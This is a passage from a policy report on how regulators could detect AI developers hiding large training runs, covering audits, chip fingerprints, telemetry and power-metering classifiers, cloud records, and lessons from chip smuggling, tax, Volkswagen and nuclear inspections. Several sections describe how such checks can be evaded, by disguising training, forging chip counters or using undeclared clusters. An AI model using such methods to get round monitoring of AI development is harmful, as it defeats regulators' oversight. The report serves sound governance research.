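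Harsh penalties could also keep some insiders quiet. Between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had taken part in the wrongdoing. An engineer who helped hide a run and could go to prison for it has good reason to say nothing, unless the law offers immunity to participants who come forward. The penalties the AI Futures Project has in mind are also harsher than a state fine of $1 million, and they would first have to be enacted.

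The suggestion is more plausible for the split between customers and training than for a single run. If a company with 100,000 H100s moved 10 percent of its capacity from customers to training for a year, it could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a dozen runs at the European threshold. Sales staff and the engineers who allocate chips would probably notice the shortage. But a single run at the threshold would occupy the whole cluster for less than three days.

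Unlike whistleblowers, auditors don't have to risk their careers to report what they find. They can add up chip-hours across departments, which perhaps no single employee can do, and they may notice a run while it is still going on. They also give a worried engineer somebody to talk to. If an auditor had a 50 percent chance of noticing a run and insiders independently had a 40 percent chance of exposing it, the combined chance would be 70 percent, just above the 67 percent threshold for the European fine.

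An auditor with an employee's access sees only the systems the company has connected to that account. A tip can reveal that other systems exist. If the few people who know about them stay loyal to the company, the auditor has to rely on the company's own records, and a company that is hiding a run has a strong reason to falsify them.

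## What can technical checks establish, and what do they leave open?

A developer can use false records to deceive an auditor who sees nothing else. Technical checks reduce this risk by taking evidence from sources the developer controls less. From weakest to strongest, they are self-reports compared by a regulator, workload records sampled by an auditor, confirmation from cloud providers, measurements by independent instruments, and tamper-resistant evidence from the hardware. Self-reports require little more than a form and a reviewer, while the hardware methods exist mostly as designs and prototypes.

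### Comparing a developer's own figures

A regulator can ask a developer to list its chips, training runs and other work, then check whether the figures add up. This compute accounting relies only on the developer's own figures, much like the comparison of two estimates that Erben and colleagues recommend for a single run.

Suppose the company with 100,000 H100s declares work that fills 85 percent of the chips' time and says they were idle for another 5 percent. The missing 10 percent is enough for a dozen runs at the European threshold, so the regulator would ask about it. But the company supplies every number, so it could add 10 points to its figure for customer use. The comparison mainly catches honest mistakes and careless lies. It also makes concealment riskier for executives, who have to make a specific false statement instead of saying nothing.

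### Auditing the company's records

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way for outsiders to audit how a company uses its chips. They want to slow the most advanced AI research by limiting the share of computing power that companies devote to it, and nobody could enforce such a limit without checking the share. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The company logs every job in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the person or customer responsible, and the model, code or data involved.
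2. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable, and the company estimates how much of its hardware was idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with unresolved discrepancies, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of some randomly chosen projects.
4. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to cheat. They estimate that with additional auditing measures, the error could be about 6 percent even under that pressure. Nobody has tested this figure on a real company. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

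An error of 6 percent may be tolerable for telling whether research takes up 20 or 64 percent of a company's compute, but it is too large to rule out an unreported run. If it means 6 percent of all compute, it would be about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year for the company with 100,000 H100s. That is enough for seven runs at the European threshold, though not for one at 10²⁶ FLOP.

The published totals also wouldn't list individual runs. A developer could truthfully report that it spent 64 percent of its compute on making models more capable without mentioning that this work included a reportable run. The descriptions of randomly selected projects wouldn't reveal the run either, because they cover only work outside that category. An auditor with the whole database could find it, but would need to be told to compare the database with the runs the developer had filed.

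The technical checks still depend on whether the database is complete. Two of Dean and Larsen's biggest worries are work done on outside computers and work that the company puts in the wrong category. Both can happen without anyone lying, so Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company isn't doing either. The log also leaves out the text of customers' conversations if the company has promised not to keep it, which makes that part of the work harder to check.

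Dean and Larsen advise companies to publish the figures through a channel that punishes misreporting. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with severe enough penalties. The first step alone would add little deterrence because California's fines are small. But they expect that chief executives and boards would order internal checks to make sure they weren't signing something false. Those checks could expose a team hiding a run from management, but they wouldn't help if management had ordered the run.

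### Why a small sample can be enough

A large company produces far more records than an auditor can read, but the auditor doesn't need to read most of them. Suppose 500 records belong to a hidden run and the auditor checks a random 1 percent of all the company's records. The chance of missing all 500 is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 percent, so the auditor has about a 99 percent chance of checking at least one.

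This result requires that the records exist, that the company can't forge them, and that the auditor can recognise one that belongs to a hidden run. If the auditor recognises such a record only one time in ten, the chance of discovery falls from 99 to 39 percent. If the company has disguised all 500 records in the same way and the auditor can't detect the disguise, checking more records won't help.

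The chance also depends on the number of records. If the same run had left only 50, the chance would again be 39 percent, and if the company had logged the whole run as one job, it would be 1 percent. An auditor should therefore sample hours of chip time rather than jobs, so that a large run has a large chance of selection however the company logs it.

The idea of policing AI training by random inspection comes largely from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model. Shavit's proposal tries to ensure that the records exist and are genuine:

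- **On the chip:** built-in software, called firmware, saves a cryptographic fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments.
- **In the data centre:** the developer keeps a transcript of each run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions. For every fingerprint, the developer has to produce a transcript of training that would have led to it.
- **In the supply chain:** a register shows who owns each chip, so that inspectors can choose chips at random and confirm that the owner still has them.

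An inspector visits the selected chip, or the owner sends it to a neutral site. The inspector checks its serial number, reads the fingerprints and looks for signs of tampering. One fingerprint from an illegal run is enough to begin proving a violation.

Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, if each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average. With those values, the formula simplifies to roughly

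inspections per year = 2.4 × (what the chips could compute in a year / size of the run)

At a company with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to check about 770 chips a year, fewer than one in every hundred, to detect a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold. Detecting a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 60 inspections a year, but detecting one the size of GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would take more than 24,000. Shavit assumes that one inspector can examine at least 1,000 chips a year, so a single inspector could do all the checks needed at the European threshold.

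Shavit assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. The number needed would grow in proportion to the world's computing power, and it would also grow if better algorithms led governments to lower the threshold.

A fingerprint saved before a training run crosses the legal threshold is consistent with a smaller, legal run, so Shavit's method guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the size of the threshold. A regulator could correct for this by planning its inspections around half the legal threshold.

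Stored fingerprints would also remove most of the advantage of finishing a run quickly. A run that uses all 100,000 chips for three days may finish before anyone has time to report it. But about a quarter of the chips would have saved a fingerprint in that time, and inspectors could still find one of those fingerprints a month later.

### Asking the cloud provider

If a developer rents its chips, a regulator can compare the developer's reports with the cloud provider's records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which a provider calculates each customer's compute from its allocation logs and bills. A customer that used 20,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 percent of peak would have performed about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator could compare that figure with the customer's report without seeing the model or its data. But a customer can rent from several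 companies at once, so the providers would have to share their figures.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) develops this into a method for catching developers that divide or disguise a run to stay below a threshold. The term "structuring" comes from finance, where it means splitting a large payment into small ones that banks don't have to report. In the paper's design, cloud providers verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central regulator, using identifiers instead of names.

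The method first marks a job as potential training if its total compute, its speed or the data rate between its machines is high enough. The compute threshold for a single job is deliberately low, for example 10²⁴ FLOP where the legal threshold is 10²⁶. It then adds up each customer's marked jobs over time and across providers, and flags the customer for inspection if the total is too large. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job can add activity to it but can't reduce the computation the training needs.

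They argue this from stated assumptions and do not measure a detection rate. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support the largest runs, that those providers will share records, and that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. They say the method would fail if developers learn to train the most advanced models at separate sites with almost no data passing between them.

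The low threshold will also produce many false alarms. At 40 percent of peak, 100,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, so a popular chatbot running on that many chips would cross the threshold every day. Seferis and Fist accept this because there are few companies to inspect, but inspectors would still have to work out whether the chatbot's chips were serving customers.

A regulator that relies on these records has to trust the provider instead of the developer, and the records are no help against a developer that owns its data centres.

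### Measuring what the chips do

Training leaves physical traces that are hard to remove. It takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, because the model also has to be corrected. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether software could recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. The readings contain no information about the content of the model or its data.

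Rahman and Tajdari collected readings once a second from more than 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and improved the classifier in response.

The classifier detected about 95 percent of unfamiliar disguises on average when their designers had not seen how it worked. When the designers had studied its workings, it detected between 43 and 87 percent. Even those results came after Rahman and Tajdari had retrained it on similar attempts. Before the retraining, the most successful disguise escaped detection 94 percent of the time. A regulator using such a classifier would need to keep it secret and update it often.

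Training on several chips together was much easier to recognise, at 99.6 percent or better, because the chips exchange data in distinctive ways. This is encouraging because every run above a reporting threshold uses many chips. But the largest machines in the tests had eight chips, and a real run may use tens of thousands.

These figures don't measure the chance of catching an entire run. A run that lasts a month gives the classifier many opportunities, so even a 43 percent rate might be enough to catch it. But a disguise that works in one hour will probably work in the next.

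The readings must also be genuine. A cloud provider can collect them from rented machines because the customer doesn't control the underlying system, but a developer that owns its machines could falsify them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that even the H100 has no sealed log, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge the chip's counters. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore apply to such developers only if manufacturers add protected readings, signed transmission and monitoring software that the owner can't replace.

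A regulator could avoid relying on the chips' own readings by putting a meter on the data centre's power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests this on simulated data. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The best of eight concealment methods hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method detected at least 87 percent of such runs.

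That concealment also required more compute. In small training experiments, reaching the same model quality took 93 to 267 percent more. If the same were true at full scale, the company with 100,000 H100s would need between six and eleven days for a run that normally takes three. A large developer could manage this, but it would have more chip time to explain.

Meters work better when the regulator also has good records of legitimate work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the electric current flowing into a chip with recordings of the work its owner has declared. The check worked when the recordings covered every declared type of work, but when one was missing, it either raised false alarms or missed undeclared training. A company that changes its software every week would need to keep supplying new recordings, and inspectors would need to make sure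 none of them contained training.

### Evidence the owner can't rewrite

The fingerprints Shavit proposes would be stronger evidence than power readings because they tie a chip to a particular model. But they depend on firmware that the owner can't replace, and many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Even with those features, someone with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections. Shavit argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice, so the plan includes physical visits.

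Re-running all of the training to check a transcript would take as much computation as the original run, so inspectors could repeat only parts of it. Even if the transcript is honest, the repeated parts may not match it exactly because of small differences between machines. Chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, might also need exemptions until inspectors can reliably tell that work from training. Shavit acknowledges that the guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner allows inspectors to monitor.

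Devices on the network cables would not require new chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that covers all data entering or leaving a data centre. It uses the same fingerprints and later spot checks as Cankaya's system for rival states. The company can watch the line to the auditor to confirm that it carries only fingerprints.

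The two sides don't need a processor they both trust, which matters because neither can easily rule out a hidden flaw in a chip the other supplied. But they do have to monitor the building to make sure no cable or radio link bypasses the device. Even then, the device can't detect what the chips are computing. Getting the results of a hidden run out of the data centre would be hard, but a model that stayed inside might go unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues are planning additional devices for the cables between the chips to measure the computation more directly.

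### How ready the six layers are

Three of the six layers of checks that Baker and colleagues describe are technical, and the other three depend on people.

| Layer | How it could reveal a hidden run | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace older chips | Some features are common, but owners can get around them without further research |
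| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips | Owners could add some versions to existing chips once engineers have developed and tested them |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate the total work and re-run samples of what the owner declared | Inspectors need a separate, trusted computing cluster | Also suitable for existing chips, but with unsolved technical problems |
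| Whistleblowers | Employees report what they know | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Nearly ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Employees may lie successfully | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information from people, computers and communications | Outsiders can't easily confirm the findings | Already in use for other purposes |

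The studies of power and telemetry have filled in some technical details since Baker and colleagues made this assessment in 2025, but they haven't yet shown that the methods work in a large commercial data centre whose owner is trying to defeat them.

Estimates of how long the remaining work will take vary with the method. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate of two to four years for new hardware to include technology that confirms a chip's work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. But according to the paper, the vast majority of the methods it surveys need years of research first.

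Physical access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras to make sure none leave the building, and examine how the machines are connected. These methods are intrusive, but a regulator could introduce them without waiting for a new generation of chips. A domestic regulator may also manage with less secure equipment than rival states would need to monitor each other, because a company has fewer resources than a government to defeat it.

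### Chips that nobody declared

All of these checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could get around almost any restriction by doing forbidden work on computers that auditors can't see. Even a classifier that recognises training 99.6 percent of the time can't detect it on a machine that sends no readings.

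The undeclared cluster needn't be very large. At 40 percent of peak speed, 5,000 H100s would reach the European threshold in 58 days. The company in the example could leave that many chips undeclared, a twentieth of its stock, and still have perfect records for all the others.

Shavit's register is meant to close this gap by tracking chips from the factory. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so there are few places to start counting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at making scattered sites work together. But a new register can't easily account for chips sold before it existed. Shavit estimated in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands, some of which governments may never be able to locate.

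Electricity use could provide an independent check. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) explores how accounting for the power on a national grid could limit the number of undeclared chips, but it excludes sites that generate their own power. Finding a small cluster would also require precise accounting. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 5,000 H100s would draw 7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might also use.

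### What the checks cost

Some checks are cheap for a large developer. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their network device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. At Shavit's inspection rate, one inspector could examine enough chips to cover a company with 100,000 of them, though designing and installing the firmware would cost far more than the inspector's salary.

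Reading detailed logs can be expensive. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI's agents, many of them millions of tokens long. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse the evidence, and still had doubts about whether the models had reported it accurately. The developer in the running example earns that much in about ten minutes, but it could be a serious expense for a public agency that has to audit several companies every month. Adding up chip-hours should cost much less than reading logs, but an auditor who found a discrepancy might have to do both.

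Collecting more detailed evidence can also slow the computing job being monitored. Rahman and Tajdari report that one earlier monitoring method, which used a tool for analysing software performance, added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. Their own method avoids this slowdown by using only basic readings, but those readings contain less information.

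The evidence may arrive too late to stop the run. Shavit's figures allow it to arrive up to 30 days after training ends, and with disclosures every two weeks, a three-day run could easily end before inspectors detected it. Inspectors could look for runs earlier, but catching one at a tenth of its final size would require about ten times as many inspections, or 7,700 a year for the company with 100,000 H100s. They would also have to analyse the results within hours.

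Loss of confidentiality may be the hardest drawback of technical checks to limit, because the most convincing evidence is often the most valuable to a competitor. Power readings reveal little about how a model works, but a training transcript contains the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, so a thief who obtained it might not need to do any training. Shavit and Cankaya both rely on fingerprints so that inspectors can check evidence without holding it, but somebody still has to examine the underlying data in a secure place, and the developer has to store it until then. A regulator could limit the exposure by starting with chip-hours and power readings, and demanding code or data only when the totals don't match.

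## What happened where other regulators relied on penalties or on inspection?

Nobody has yet tried these checks on an AI developer determined to cheat, and no authority appears to have fined a developer for hiding a training run. Regulators of computer chips, income tax, cars and nuclear material have longer track records. The table compares four of their cases by what the cheater stood to gain, how likely discovery was, how large the penalty was, and whether anyone could undo the harm.

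| Case | Gain from cheating | Chance of detection | Penalty | Could anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips smuggled to China | Tens of millions of dollars on a large order | Perhaps 40 percent of the smuggled computing power has come to light | Up to twice the value of the sale, plus prison, but few smugglers have paid | No, once the chips had arrived |
| Danish income tax | The tax saved | Very high for income that employers or banks report, much lower for the rest | The same law for both kinds of income | Largely, by collecting the unpaid tax |
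| Volkswagen's diesel cars | Sales in the American market | Low in official tests, until outsiders measured the cars on the road | About $20 billion in the United States | Only in part |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | A nuclear weapon | Low at sites that Iraq hadn't declared | International sanctions, which already applied because Iraq had invaded Kuwait | Yes, because Iraq hadn't finished a bomb |

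The chip smuggling, Volkswagen and Iraq cases attracted attention because somebody cheated, so we can't use them to estimate how often penalties or inspections succeed. If a company considers cheating but decides against it, there is no public case to study. The Danish evidence doesn't have this problem, because it comes from a random sample of taxpayers.

### Smuggled AI chips

American export controls are the closest test, because they too require a government to find computing power that people have reason to hide. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules in October 2023 and April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers nevertheless brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's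 AI computing power, and about as much as xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI combined two separate estimates. The first used indictments and press investigations to list alleged diversions from the legal supply chain, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, about 200 to 12,000. After an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, the median was 700,000.

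Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. According to press reports, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI doesn't know where the missing 50,000 or so went, so it models the number that reached China as anywhere from none to all of them.

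Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate to produce its diversion estimate, so the estimate can't be used to measure how well the authorities detect smuggling. Partly on the basis of studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, it assumed that about 25 percent of diversion had come to light, with a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. The grey-market estimate doesn't depend on that assumption. If smugglers moved 700,000 H100-equivalents and all the allegations are true, about 40 percent of that total has come to light. Because the grey-market figure is uncertain, the share could be as low as an eighth or close to the whole.

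Much of this detection came too late to stop the chips from reaching China, and a conviction doesn't bring them back. Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, since catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments.

The penalties were heavy on paper. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows a civil fine of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Wilful offenders can also go to prison for up to 20 years. In one of the cases Epoch AI lists, servers that would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million. A fine of twice the sale price would be $206 million, almost four times the profit. By Becker's condition, it would deter a smuggler who expected at least a 26 percent chance of having to pay it, or at least a 20 percent chance if the government also took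 the profit. The European fine in the running example is only one and a half times the developer's gain.

Few smugglers seem to have paid such fines. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, finds that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. Smugglers use simple methods, such as setting up overseas shell companies and labeling the chips as tea or toys. A shell company may own nothing that a court could seize, and resellers inside China break no Chinese law. CNAS also calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while the responsible American agency had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

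Weak detection and enforcement therefore explain more of the smuggling than small penalties do. Suppose 40 percent of smuggling is discovered, but only a quarter of the people responsible pay. The chance of paying is then 10 percent, well below both thresholds. Doubling the maximum fine would lower the thresholds to 13 and 11 percent, still above that chance. If half of those discovered had to pay, the chance would rise to 20 percent, and the existing fine would come close to deterring a smuggler who also lost the profit.

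Epoch AI estimates that chip smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025 under the same statute, partly because new restrictions made smuggled chips more valuable. But nobody knows how much smuggling there would have been without the threat of prison and fines. Smuggled chips amount to only about 3 percent of the world's stock, and most companies that could divert their chips apparently don't.

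CNAS recommends stronger enforcement and technical assurance to reduce smuggling. It recommends giving the agency a larger budget and paying informants, much as the SEC does. It would also require exporters to notify the government when controlled chips change hands, and have chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip isn't in China.

An AI developer with offices, customers and billions in assets is much easier to punish than a shell company. But smuggling makes unreported runs harder to find, because smuggled chips are not recorded in any register. One broker reportedly arranged an order of 2,400 H100s, nearly half of what an undeclared cluster would need to reach the European threshold in 58 days. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to the site, but they came to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly.

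### Tax audits in Denmark

Tax offices seem to rely on signed returns and the fear of an audit, but an experiment in Denmark suggests that another safeguard prevents most cheating. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

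The auditors found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the tax office, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer reported. An earlier version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts the evasion rates at 0.3 percent and 37 percent. Since third parties report 95 percent of all income, the overall rate is only about 2 percent. An official who saw only that figure might conclude that Danes are unusually honest or very afraid of fines.

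The same tax law covered self-reported income and income reported by third parties. The main difference was the chance of detection, because an employee who understates a salary contradicts a number the tax office already has. The audits and letters led people to declare more self-reported income the next year, so the fear of inspection had some effect. They made no difference to income that third parties reported, where there was little evasion left to prevent. The 37 percent figure may be too low, because it includes only the evasion that auditors found.

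A developer that rents its chips is like the employee, because the cloud provider has its own record of how much computing the developer bought. But a cloud provider that owns a share of the developer usually has more reason to cover for it than an employer has to cover for its staff. A developer that owns its data centres is more like a self-employed plumber. The regulator could use chip makers' sales records to work out how much the developer could have trained, much as the plumber's pipe purchases give a rough idea of the number of jobs, but it couldn't tell from them whether a particular run took place.

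Late discovery also does less damage in tax enforcement than in AI regulation. If an audit uncovers unpaid tax after three years, the taxpayer can pay it with interest, and the government has lost fairly little. A regulator that learns of a hidden model after three years has no comparable way to recover what it lost.

### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

Volkswagen cheated on U.S. emissions tests despite risking a penalty of billions of dollars. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006. They realised they couldn't meet new limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. So they wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test, whose driving pattern was public, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the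 test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, starting with the 2009 model year.

The cars passed the official tests for years. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements that didn't match the laboratory results. Federal and Californian regulators began testing cars and asking increasingly detailed questions. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees used data to blame the mismatch on innocent mechanical problems. The company also installed a software update that helped cars recognise the test, which it described to regulators and customers as an improvement. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

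Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reported that the law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 per car, or slightly more than $18 billion in total. Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion over the cars and the environmental damage. Together these come to $20 billion, or about $34,000 per car.

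A penalty that large should have deterred the company even if it expected to escape most of the time. Suppose Volkswagen gained $5,000 from each car, or about $3 billion in all. If it had foreseen a $20 billion bill, a 15 percent chance of being caught would have been enough to deter it. But the bill came about eight years after the first cars went on sale. At a 10 percent discount rate, it was worth about $9.3 billion at the start, so the chance of being caught would have had to be about 32 percent.

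Volkswagen's managers may have thought the risk was lower than that, because their software was so good at passing the tests. Perhaps nobody did the calculation. The engineers had an engine that didn't work as promised, and selling "clean diesel" cars in America was an important goal for their superiors. The people who chose to cheat also wouldn't have to pay the $20 billion themselves.

Punishing those people has been slow. An American grand jury indicted six executives and employees in January 2017, but prosecutors believed that five of them were in Germany. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal* (2026) describes a deal requiring Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, to pay €4.1 million, about 1.4 percent of the roughly €300 million in damage attributed to him. The newspaper reported in October 2026 that a court had overturned the shareholders' approval of the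 deal. In November, more than eleven years after Volkswagen's admission, German courts were restarting a fraud trial, according to LKZ's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026).

Regulators had threatened Volkswagen with fines and inspected its cars, but the company knew exactly what the inspection would involve. A different kind of measurement, which its engineers hadn't prepared for, exposed the fraud. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the agency announced screening for software that cheats emissions tests a week after it formally accused the company. The later settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed the fraud.

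Developers could likewise design a hidden run to evade a published check. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, the classifier for spotting training did worst against people who had studied how it worked. A regulator that relies on one such classifier risks repeating the failure of the emissions test. If it also meters the power supply or counts chips, the developer has to fake several things at once.

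Volkswagen could repair or buy back the cars, and regulators approved modifications between January 2017 and July 2018. The settlements also included nearly $3 billion for environmental projects. But people had been breathing the extra pollution for years, and the payments could not reverse its effects on their health.

### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

Nuclear inspectors visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s but missed a weapons programme that nearly succeeded. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the IAEA had designed its system around the facilities that states declared. Inspectors measured nuclear material at those sites, checked the layout of buildings and used surveillance equipment, but the system repeatedly failed to detect sites that states hadn't declared.

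The scale of the programme became clear only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. Iraq had carried out some of the secret work at Tuwaitha, the same complex where inspectors were checking its declared reactors, but the inspectors had no authority to look in the other buildings. The IAEA had goals for how quickly inspectors should detect missing material, but these did not help them find secret work in buildings they never entered.

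The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement it approved in 1997. States that accept it must declare more than their nuclear material, including some non-nuclear facilities next to nuclear ones. Inspectors can also visit suspicious sites with much less political difficulty. They follow up tips from national intelligence agencies and the IAEA's own, more limited, information rather than searching the whole country.

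Baker finds no known major failure by this stronger system. The same is true of the strongest systems for limiting American and Russian weapons and for detecting nuclear tests. This record is encouraging but limited, because it includes at most a few known attempts at serious violations. If three states had tried to cheat, a system that catches only 80 percent of cheats would still have had about a 50 percent chance of catching all three. Undiscovered violations also wouldn't appear in the record.

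Even the weaker system may have done some good. According to Baker, every weapons programme it missed was either discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. Checks on declared material probably also forced states to build separate secret facilities, which took time and money. In Iraq, though, the inspectors got in only after a war.

AI chips emit no radiation, which makes them harder to track than nuclear material. Baker says uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to follow because they emit radiation and are fairly rare. Smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips. On secrecy, the nuclear record is more favourable to inspection, because nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons.

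Baker recommends starting with a limited system that has the legal authority to expand quickly. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and inspections to prevent the spread of weapons covered only research reactors before they covered every nuclear facility. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq. An AI regulator could avoid a similar delay if its founding law already let inspectors visit sites that a developer hadn't declared.

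### Certainty and severity

In Becker's condition, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of being caught. But research on ordinary crime finds that the two effects are far from equal. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Durlauf and Nagin find very strong evidence that certainty deters and little evidence that harsher penalties add much.

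Several of the studies that Nagin reviews tested severity more or less in isolation:

- **Adult courts in Florida:** offenders face much harsher penalties once they turn 18, but their offending barely fell at that age.
- **Gun crime in Richmond, Virginia:** longer federal sentences had no apparent effect on gun homicides.
- **Repeat offenders in California:** people who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people who didn't. The cost of the extra prison time probably far exceeded the benefit.

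More visible policing had clearer effects. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled patrols at some high-crime locations, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. When terrorism alerts increased the number of police in central Washington by about 50 percent, crime there fell too.

Nagin still sees a role for penalties. In another randomised trial, people with unpaid court fines became much more likely to pay when they faced an almost certain jail term, even a short one. The punishment has to be unpleasant enough to matter, but beyond some point extra severity adds little. A $1 million fine is surely below that point for a developer that earns as much in 26 minutes, so California could probably deter more violations by raising it. Raising a $600 million fine to $6 billion might add much less, although no study shows where the effect levels off for a company of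 that size.

The policing evidence also applies less well to hidden training runs, which are more like fraud than street crime. When the German army arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street crimes such as robbery immediately rose sharply, but fraud was less affected, presumably because patrols had never done much to prevent it. Similarly, putting more inspectors outside a data centre wouldn't deter anyone if the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing.

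Nagin argues that police deter crime mainly by being present before it happens, and there is little evidence that better investigations afterwards make capture more likely. For AI, this favours auditors who work at the company during training over investigators who reconstruct a run years later. This is only an analogy, since investigators of a company can demand the kind of records that a burglar would not keep.

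### From individuals to a handful of companies

Studies of companies give less support to deterrence of any kind. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a page on CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime prevention methods, classes legal deterrence of corporate crime as ineffective. The rating relies on a 2014 review that combined 5 studies of laws, 18 of regulatory policies and 10 of punitive sanctions, and found no significant effect on companies' offending for any of the three approaches.

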